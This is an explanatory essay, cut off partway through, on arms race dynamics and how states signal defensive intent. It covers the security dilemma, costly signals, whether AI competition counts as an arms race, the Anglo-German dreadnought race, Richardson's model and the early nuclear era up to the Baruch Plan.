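# Arms race dynamics and signals of defensive intent in AI development

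## Arms races, the security dilemma and costly signals

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up their military capability largely in response to one another. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some races start or restart with a technological leap, an advance that sharply cuts the value of existing arms. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, is a standard example. Many officials and researchers now apply the term "arms race" to artificial intelligence (AI), where the rivals include both states and AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

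An arms race can start even if nobody wants to attack. A state that builds defences may look to its neighbour as if it is preparing for war, and the neighbour then arms too. Political scientists have therefore spent decades studying reassurance, which is how a state can convince rivals that it does not intend to attack or coerce them, and why the attempt so often fails.

### The security dilemma

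The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Groups that live with no authority above them fear attack, gather power to feel safe, and so give their neighbours a reason to gather more. The historian Herbert Butterfield described its psychology at about the same time. A government knows its own intentions are peaceful, assumes its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's alarm as a sign of hostility. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the definition most scholars now use, that many of the means by which a state increases its own security decrease the security of others. Unlike bars on a house's windows, which threaten no neighbour, a navy built to protect shipping can also blockade other countries, whatever its builder intends.

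Jervis explains the security dilemma with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate to trap a stag will all eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will cooperate. A British officer reasoned similarly in a 1903 memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain. If Britain and Russia both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The officer concluded that Britain should build, but, as Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

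The severity of the security dilemma depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A large state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that a single attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

### Jervis's four situations

Jervis traced the severity of the dilemma to two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. Part of the balance is the relative cost of attack and defence. Suppose that fifty cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack, and that each side treats the other's reply as a new threat. An extra $100 million then prompts $50 million in reply, then $25 million, and so on, until the extra spending totals about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, every round is bigger than the last and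 the race has no natural end. A state in a crisis also has reason to strike first if attacking is easier than absorbing a blow. Beliefs about the balance can be as damaging as the balance itself. Before 1914 most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

The other variable is distinguishability, meaning how well an outsider can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor gives warning by the weapons it buys, and governments can agree to ban weapons that are useful for attack. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because it depended on which end of the weapon one was facing. Jervis does not go that far, since forts, for instance, cannot occupy anyone's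 territory. But his own evidence gives the sceptics considerable support. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops. And in 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies. Defences can make it easier for a state to attack, which is also the worry about missile defence.

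Jervis combines the two variables into four situations and illustrates them with nuclear missiles. Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meaning of "defensive". Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on being able to retaliate after an attack. Weapons that can only retaliate are therefore defensive, and anything that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate is offensive.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
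|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. *Example:* land-based missiles that are easy to destroy, or that carry several separately aimed warheads | A milder dilemma: each side can be fairly secure without gravely endangering the other. *Example:* well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
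| **Outsiders can tell offence from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. *Example:* missile submarines that the other side is able to hunt down | Doubly stable. *Example:* missile submarines that the other side cannot find |

The number of warheads on each missile affects whether striking first pays off militarily. An attacker that must use more than one missile to destroy one protected missile uses up its own force faster than its rival's, but the reverse is true if each of its missiles carries several accurate warheads. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use for finding other submarines, which takes specialised anti-submarine forces, so a state can show restraint by not building those forces.

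Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the milder dilemma in the table's upper right. He placed Europe before 1914 near the doubly dangerous corner, but thought it would have been in the doubly stable one if its leaders had understood their weapons.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the view that a greater advantage for the attacker always makes matters worse. It presents a formal model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a strong advantage, falls as offence gains, and then partly recovers, so the lowest point is somewhere in the middle. If the model is right, a modest shift from the offensive extreme towards defence could leave both states worse off.

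### The commitment problem

Knowing a rival's intentions would not remove all uncertainty, because intentions change. Jervis noted that decision makers cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. In 1995, James Fearon developed this idea into a general explanation of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it, Fearon argued, is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a side cannot bind itself today not to exploit greater power tomorrow. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the commitment problem alone can lead to war when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

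In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, divide something worth 100 a year for two years. A would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.2 next year, once B's new weapon arrives. Each side loses 10 in a war, and the winner keeps everything for the time that remains.

- Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A, and leaves B with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.
- A better deal exists for both. B could give A the whole 100 this year and 40 next year, which makes 140 for A and 60 for B.
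- But next year A's threat of war will be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so B will have no reason to hand over more than 10.

A can foresee this. It can expect at most 110 from peace, so it attacks, even though both sides know every number and B would gladly have promised more. This is a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A attacks because the shift is so large. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, its threat next year would still be worth 40, and peace could bring it 140.

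In AI, the feared shift is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war over such fears before, but give three reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to picture the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They still do not rule out war, especially if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

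### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without sacrificing anything, whether or not it is true. Peaceful and aggressive governments both claim to be peaceful, so a wary rival learns little from the claim. A costly signal is an action that is evidence of peaceful intentions because an aggressive actor would be less willing to take it.

Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state sinks costs when it takes a loss now, whatever happens later, for instance by scrapping working missiles. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public pledge that would disgrace its leaders if they dropped it. Sunk costs need no enforcement, but they don't constrain what the state does later. Tied hands do, but only if somebody would notice the breach, so they usually depend on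 verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment.

Expense alone does not make a signal. What counts is the difference between what a defensive state and an aggressive state would do. Suppose a rival thinks it 60% likely that a state is defensive, and then sees it build a missile shield. If defensive and aggressive states would both build one with probability 0.9, the revised estimate is

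(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%.

The shield may have cost billions and it has told the rival nothing. Now suppose that the state accepts inspection, and that 80% of defensive states but only 20% of aggressive ones would do so:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%.

Refusing inspection would also change the estimate, lowering the probability that a state is defensive to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%. The fifth of defensive states that refuse for reasons of their own would therefore come under undue suspicion.

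The result is sensitive to the inputs. A rival who starts at 20% reaches only 50% after the same acceptance. If aggressive states learn that accepting inspection earns trust, and 60% of them start to accept, the estimate rises only from 60% to 67%. The result also depends on the rival's own probabilities, which the signalling state can only guess. Even the 86% is an estimate of what the state wants now, so a successful signal does not solve the commitment problem.

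### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, makes the best-known case against calling AI competition an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for cases where the military spending of two or more rivals grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year in real terms and sometimes by 20 to 25%, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

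Others have since made the first half of the argument. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that nobody agrees on how to measure a lead in AI, whereas one could count battleships and missiles. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, objects that the arms race metaphor presents a broad driver of economic growth as a zero-sum contest.

The spending half of Scharre's objection is weaker than it looks, because 0.7% is AI's share of the budget and Wallace's test concerns growth. AI spending was so small a share that it could hardly have met the test however fast it grew. Had the $5 billion doubled within a year, the whole budget would have grown by about 0.7%. To add five percentage points to budget growth on its own, military AI spending would have had to grow eightfold. The published summary of podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's October 2025 interview with Scharre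 gives a later figure, roughly 1% of the US defence budget. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that AI's share grew by about 7% a year, and AI spending somewhat faster if the budget also grew. This is so close to Wallace's threshold that rounding could determine whether it was met. Wallace also required abnormal growth on both sides, and these estimates exclude China. They also stop before 2026, so Scharre's objection about military budgets is plausible for the years to 2025 but untested for 2026.

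Company investment should be counted separately. Private firms make most AI investments, and as Scharre says, including them would raise the total but weaken the case for the word "arms", since most of the money does not go into weapons. That is a fair point about definitions, but it will do little to reassure foreign military planners, who have no guarantee that a model built for commercial customers will stay out of military use.

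Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by contrast, accept the label and call arms race dynamics in military AI "already observable". They set no spending threshold, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as an arms race. The label itself may have consequences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* warns that governments that wrongly believe they are in a race will arm more than they need to, and that an adversary can fake progress in AI fairly easily.

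Even if Scharre is right about the label, the security dilemma remains, as he acknowledges. He worries most about speed. A military that uses machines to make decisions faster puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, even if the machines decide badly, until people can no longer control how a war escalates or ends. He also fears that rivals will skimp on testing, and cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition before a crash from that condition killed 19 people in April 2000. But the Osprey's managers were trying to meet funding deadlines, so the case is better evidence that militaries cut corners than that foreign competition causes them to.

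AI may sharpen the security dilemma because it is general-purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) identifies uncertainty about how a rival will use AI in war and how powerful the technology will become as contributing to the dilemma. Both uncertainties affect how well states can distinguish defensive from offensive capabilities, since the same software can support routine logistics or an attack.

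Scharre's proposed remedy includes costly signals, such as spending on AI safety research and on facilities for testing military systems. Careful states are more likely than reckless ones to spend on these, so the spending should help other states tell the two apart. It is less useful for telling peaceful states from aggressive ones, because an aggressor also wants weapons that work.

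## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race, 1898-1914

At the end of the nineteenth century, Britain had the world's largest navy and tried to keep it as strong as the next two combined. Germany had a strong army and a small fleet for coastal defence. In 1898 Germany began to build a battle fleet for use against Britain, and the two countries competed to build warships until shortly before they went to war in 1914. During this race Britain introduced HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship that made every older one seem outdated.

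### The risk fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of German naval procurement in 1897, designed Germany's naval building programme. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), a history of the race, describes a June 1897 memorandum in which Tirpitz told Kaiser Wilhelm II that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy and asked for 19 battleships to face it in the North Sea. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed Navy Laws in 1898 and 1900, the second of which doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships. Because the laws fixed the size of the fleet, they committed Germany to building it and left later parliaments little chance to cut it.

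Tirpitz wanted a "risk fleet" of two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones in the North Sea. Britain might still win a battle against such a fleet, but it would lose so many ships that France or Russia, its other rivals, could then overpower it. Tirpitz expected a British government that understood this to leave Germany alone, or to offer it colonial concessions in exchange for friendship.

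*The "Risk Fleet"* (1900) is a draft memorandum by Tirpitz's budget officials at the Imperial Naval Office on how to secure Germany against an English attack. The officials reasoned that England had no army to protect it if its home fleet lost a battle. They calculated that the German battle fleet would grow from one-third of England's strength under the first Navy Law to two-thirds under the second. They thought England could not restore its lead because it had many ageing ships to replace and struggled to recruit sailors. They concluded that a strong battle fleet would "ensure the peace".

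Germany's fleet could deter Britain only by exposing it to invasion, so Germany could not deter Britain without also threatening it. Britain had a small army and by 1900 got 58% of its calories from abroad. If it lost control of the North Sea, it could starve, whereas Germany would still be the strongest power on the continent without a battle fleet. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told the Cabinet that Germany was building its fleet with a view to war with Britain. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, argued in 1907 that German policy might simply be confused, but that Britain was in the same danger either way.

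British suspicion was partly justified. According to Skold, Tirpitz and Wilhelm presented the fleet to the Reichstag as protection for German trade and avoided saying that they meant it for use against Britain. Tirpitz also seems to have regarded two-thirds of British strength as a minimum, though Skold concedes that little documentary evidence shows him seeking equality. At the least, he wanted to prevent a British blockade, and without that threat Germany could press its claims overseas much harder. The security dilemma therefore explains only part of the race, because Germany wanted to be able to coerce Britain as well as to be safe from it.

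Tirpitz expected Britain to consider a preventive attack during what he called the "danger zone", the years when his fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to fight it. He thought Germany would be through it by 1905, and until then he wanted German diplomats to be conciliatory towards Britain. Their conciliation was little evidence of defensive intent, since a Germany that planned to use its leverage later would also have been conciliatory. Shortly before the war, Tirpitz expected the danger zone to end in 1915.

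The plan also assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia and keep its ships scattered around the world. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, got rid of its obsolete ships and brought many of its best ships home.

### What made Dreadnought a leap

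Most battleships of 1905 carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. The mixture became a handicap as fighting ranges lengthened. At 6,000 yards, gunners had to correct their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and the splashes from the small guns hid those from the big ones. Longer-range torpedoes were also making it dangerous to come close enough for the small guns to be effective.

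Dreadnought, which Britain launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns. Eight could fire to the same side, twice as many as on an older ship. Because its heavy guns were all one size, an observer on the mast could judge a whole salvo at once, and electrical instruments passed the range and the aiming correction to the turrets. Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which drove it at 21 knots. Older battleships could reach 18 or 19 knots in theory and, by Skold's account, about 14 in practice. A faster ship could choose the range, ideally one at which its own guns hit and the enemy's did not. Dreadnought cost £181,000 more than the previous type, a difference of roughly a tenth of its price.

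The table shows how Britain's lead changed. Its last three rows include battlecruisers, which Fisher introduced alongside Dreadnought. They had similar guns but less armour and more speed.

| | Britain | Germany | German ships per 100 British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older battleships, begun 1889-1905 | 52 | 24 | 46 |
| New types in service, end of 1906 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New types in service, March 1912 | 15 | 9 | 60 |
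| New types in service, August 1914 | 29 | about 17 | 59 |

The old battleships could still fight, and Germany took six of them to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. A count of only the new types, which cuts Britain's lead from 28 ships to one, therefore overstates the loss. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard reference book, rated Dreadnought equal to two or three ordinary battleships. At three to one, Britain's older ships were worth about 17 dreadnoughts and Germany's 8. The ratio between the two fleets had not changed, but Germany now needed about 9 new ships to close the gap instead of 28.

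### Whether Britain threw away its own lead

Japan and the United States were already working on all-big-gun battleships when Britain began Dreadnought. Japan had begun the battleship Satsuma about five months earlier, with plans for twelve 12-inch guns, and fitted only four of them because guns were scarce. American designers started work on such a ship in 1904, and their navy ordered two in March 1906. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the Royal Navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its own fleet when it was at its strongest, but his complaint makes sense only if no other country was about to build a ship like Dreadnought.

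The Japanese and American ships had ordinary steam engines and were nearly three knots slower, so Britain did make part of the advance happen sooner. But its real choice was whether to go first, because every navy could follow the argument about gunnery and Britain's old battleships would probably have lost much of their value within a few years anyway.

Building the first dreadnought suited Britain because it built battleships fastest. Dreadnought put to sea a year and a day after construction formally began, though the dockyard had stockpiled material and prefabricated parts for months beforehand. German yards needed 42 months for a battleship, or 35 if they rushed. Britain's next dreadnought, Bellerophon, is a fairer comparison at 26 months, which was still much faster than Germany. Tirpitz was so unprepared that he nearly resigned. Germany began no battleships between August 1905 and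 June 1907, and he expected the new ones to cost twice as much as the old. Skold concludes that Dreadnought hurt Tirpitz rather than putting Germany on an equal footing with Britain.

The new ships were too big for the Kiel Canal, which let Germany's fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing round Denmark, so Germany also had to enlarge it. The work cost more than 200 million marks, about the price of five or six of Germany's first dreadnoughts. This was a heavy burden, but Germany paid for both the canal and the ships. *Lessons of the Dreadnought*, by the novelist John McKeon, repeats the theory that enlarging the canal would make an arms race cripplingly expensive for Germany, but gives no figure. Fisher had predicted that war would follow as soon as the enlarged canal was finished. It was ready in June 1914, and war began in August.

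On balance, Britain traded a large lead it was likely to lose for a smaller one it could defend. Germany gained ground, going from 46 ships per 100 British ships to about 60, but never reached the 67 that Tirpitz wanted. Germany would have made some of that gain without Dreadnought, because the 1900 law already provided for a much bigger fleet.

### The scare of 1909 and the fear of a British strike

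Germany sped up its naval construction just after Britain had slowed its own. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted money for old-age pensions. It ordered three of the new capital ships in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908, and it tried to put arms limits on the agenda of the 1907 peace conference at The Hague. Germany refused to discuss them, and in March 1908 the Reichstag raised German construction from three ships a year to four. British ministers could describe their cuts as restraint, but Tirpitz could just as well see them as confirming his officials' 1900 prediction that Britain would be unable to keep up.

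That autumn the British naval attaché in Berlin mistakenly reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. A shipyard in Danzig had asked for a 1909 contract early to avoid laying off workers. The Admiralty suspected a secret acceleration, and in March 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The German government assured Britain that it would not have 13 until the end of 1912.

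The German assurance was accurate. Germany had 9 dreadnoughts in March 1912 and reached 13 that autumn. But the assurance was only a statement, and Britain had no way to check it. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, and the Conservative opposition took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The ministers agreed on four, with four more if necessary, and Britain then built all eight.

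Germans feared a surprise attack too. In 1807 the Royal Navy had attacked Copenhagen and carried off the fleet of neutral Denmark, and some British editors now discussed in print whether to "Copenhagen" the German fleet. Fisher was willing to do it, and Skold notes that he returned to the idea during a crisis over Morocco in 1905-06. In December 1904 the German ambassador to London had to persuade Wilhelm that no attack was coming. In January 1907 parents in Kiel kept their children home from school because of a rumour that Fisher was on his way.

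The fear was reasonable, but British governments never adopted the plan. Britain faced no sudden shift in power, because it could stay ahead by building more ships. Battleships took years to build, so Britain could respond to a German programme before its ships entered service.

### Why reassurance failed

Kaiser Wilhelm II was the least successful of those who tried to offer reassurance. In October 1908 the *Daily Telegraph* published an interview in which he called the English "mad as March hares" for doubting his friendship and said his fleet was meant for the Far East. Many British readers concluded that he was either unstable or trying to manipulate them. The German ships were built to fight in the North Sea, which was better evidence of Germany's plans than his statements.

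Exchanging building data was a more promising idea. After the 1909 scare Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, suggested that each country let the other's naval attachés see the progress of work in its shipyards. A country that reported its construction honestly would have lost little by agreeing, and a visit to Danzig might have settled the question of the extra battleship. Germany refused inspection. Later talks about sharing figures became tied to its demand for a broader political agreement, and they had produced nothing by the time of another crisis over Morocco in 1911. Inspectors could not have found out what Germany wanted its fleet for, but they could have checked the number of ships it was building, which had caused the panic in Britain in 1909.

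In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin. Tirpitz was preparing another navy bill, which Britain wanted Germany to cut substantially. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany could not be called the aggressor. Grey would promise only that Britain would neither make nor join an unprovoked attack.

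Britain and Germany faced a commitment problem because each wanted a concession that would leave the other exposed. If Britain stood aside while Germany defeated France, it might face a much stronger Germany, free to resume building ships. If Germany cut its fleet first, it would have no leverage over Britain when a war came. Britain was also already winning the race, so it had little reason to offer concessions to slow Germany down. The Reichstag passed the navy bill that June.

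In March 1912 Winston Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would begin any capital ships. If Germany gave up its three, he said, Britain would give up five. Compliance would have been fairly easy to verify, since a battleship is hard to hide while it is being built. But a holiday would have preserved Britain's lead and left German yards without work. Churchill announced in the same speech that Britain would maintain a 60% advantage in dreadnoughts and would begin two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. Wilhelm replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913, again without success.

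By then Germany was falling behind without any treaty. Britain ordered ten dreadnoughts in its 1912 and 1913 programmes, one of them a gift from the Malay States, while Germany ordered five dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in its own. Russia was rearming, and Germany gave priority to its army. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept ten German battleships to Britain's sixteen. This was the closest the two countries came to agreeing on a ratio, and it came when Germany could no longer afford a better one. By August 1914 Germany had fallen short of even that ratio.

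### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Let x and y be the armaments of two states. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one state's armaments grow. Three things determine it:

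- **Reaction.** The first state arms faster the more its rival has, by an amount ky. The rival reacts by lx.
- **Fatigue.** Armaments are expensive, so the more a state already has, the less it wants to add. The terms −ax and −by represent this.
- **Grievance.** The constants g and h represent hostility or ambition that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. Goodwill makes them negative.

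Armaments stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

To see whether the states will settle there, suppose the first permanently adds one unit of arms. The second will eventually add l/b units in response, and the first will then add k/a times that, or kl/ab units. As in Jervis's $100 million example, the race settles if each round is smaller than the last, which here means ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater than ab, the buildup grows without limit.

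With a = b = 0.4, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 4, each state's armaments settle at 20. If k and l rise to 0.5, both states' armaments grow without limit.

A technological leap resets x and y, the two states' levels of arms. If both states are at 20 and an invention makes all their arms worthless, each one's growth rate jumps from 0 to 4 and they climb back towards 20, paying for a second arsenal. If one state was ahead, the leap shrinks its lead at once, but in a stable race the starting values gradually stop mattering, and reaction, fatigue and grievance determine how far ahead that state ends up. That fits the naval race reasonably well. Dreadnought cut Britain's lead in ships almost to nothing, and Britain rebuilt a good part of it because it had money and shipyards and feared invasion.

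Starting values matter much more when reactions are strong but the two states bear each other some goodwill. With a = b = 0.4, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = −1, two equally armed states will race upwards if they begin above 10 and disarm if they begin below it. A leap that cut both from 12 to 4 would therefore end the race. The period just after a leap could be a good time to negotiate if this goodwill exists, but Britain and Germany had little of it in 1906. A real leap may also change the coefficients, for example by making each new ship more expensive or each rival ship more frightening.

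Richardson tested his model on the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, with spending growing faster the higher it got. The model predicts this pattern for a runaway race, but he had only four points and left Britain out. The equations also do not allow for a government changing its mind, as Germany did when it turned back to its army. Richardson knew this and said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

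### Whether arms races cause war

A runaway race in Richardson's model ends in enormous spending, which does not necessarily mean war. In 1979 Michael Wallace tested whether arms races were linked to war, using 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each pair of states, he estimated how fast military spending was growing on each side before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted an arms race if the product was above 90. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with 86 disputes, counting an arms race only if military spending had grown by at least 8% a year on both sides over the previous three years.

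| | Wallace | Diehl |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes with an arms race that led to war | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Disputes without an arms race that led to war | 3 of 71 (4%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Wallace's result looks like strong evidence that arms races are dangerous, but Diehl's suggests at most a weak link between arms races and war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without an arms race.

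One reason for the difference is how Wallace and Diehl counted wars. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his 26 wars. Britain against Germany and France against Germany in 1914 counted as two confirmations, though both had the same origin. Diehl did not count a war again each time it spread.

Their definitions also differ. Because Wallace multiplied the two states' growth rates, a very fast build-up by one could make up for a slow build-up by the other. Growth of 30% and 4% gives 120, which counts as a race. Growth of 10% and 8% gives 80, which does not count, though it would pass Diehl's test. Wallace could therefore classify a state that was arming for a war of conquest as a participant in an arms race, even if its victim had barely reacted. Diehl's stricter test left him with just 12 races, so one more war would have raised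 his rate from 25% to 33%.

In 1997, Susan Sample compared the competing measures on a common set of cases. She found that disputes during mutual build-ups were more likely to escalate, and that some that did not escalate at first led to war within five years. She later found that the link held before 1945 but not in the nuclear age, when war between great powers had become far more dangerous.

All these studies begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that deterred one. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead started with pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years, and found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This counts against the idea that arms races usually keep the peace, but it does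 not prove that they cause war, because governments also arm when they already expect to fight.

The Anglo-German race is hard to use as evidence for or against the view that arms races cause wars. Britain and Germany did go to war after a long arms race, but the crisis began in the Balkans, after Germany had largely given up trying to catch up with the Royal Navy. The race contributed indirectly, by drawing Britain closer to France and making British leaders less willing to stand aside when Germany attacked France.

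## The atomic bomb, international control and the missile gap, 1939-1961

Between 1939 and 1961, the United States twice rushed to build a weapon because it thought a dictatorship might build it first. It built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and intercontinental missiles for fear of a Soviet lead. But Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, and the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles. Between these two episodes, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, and it offered to put them under international control on terms that the Soviet Union refused.

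### The race with Germany

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, feared that Hitler would get a bomb. He drafted a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project, as it became known, cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Many of its scientists were refugees from Europe who wanted an American bomb in case Germany built one, because it might deter Hitler from using his.

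Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, explains that a German bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that arms factories needed the same workers and raw materials. German physicists continued small-scale reactor research. The Allies knew little of this at the time.

In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter. That November, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that German researchers had not yet achieved a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done so two years earlier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not fully convinced that Germany had no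 bomb programme until April 1945, when Alsos seized most of the country's uranium ore.

Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over the news that Germany was out of the race. He wrote in 1985 that some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, some because a bomb might shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared harming their careers. He also recalled Groves, the head of the project, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves had another rival in mind well before he knew that Germany had dropped out. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but it never reached him.

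### The American monopoly

The United States had very few bombs in the early years of its monopoly. The official figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but in both series the arsenal stayed small until 1948.

| US atomic weapons | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
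|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

Even these numbers flatter the arsenal, since in April 1947 not one of the bombs was fully assembled.

The United States had the classic motive for a preventive attack, because its advantage was bound to shrink. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected the lead to last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But American planners did not think they could win easily. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee concluded that this would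 not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe. Most officials also did not feel that time was about to run out. A month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for it. Truman also rejected preventive war in principle, and said so publicly in 1950.

The American atomic monopoly gave Washington little power over Soviet behaviour. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would bomb Soviet cities over the government of Poland. In 1946 Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In June 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs, he blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade 11 months later, after Western countries had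 shown they could supply the city by air.

Stalin was meanwhile working to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, dates the start of his crash programme to August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing. Spies at Los Alamos gave Soviet scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the scientists copied for their first test.

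### The Baruch Plan

Bush and Conant had concluded that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. Their thinking led to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal based on the report to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control atomic energy from the mine onwards. The authority would survey and control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use research reactors and do other less dangerous work under licence.

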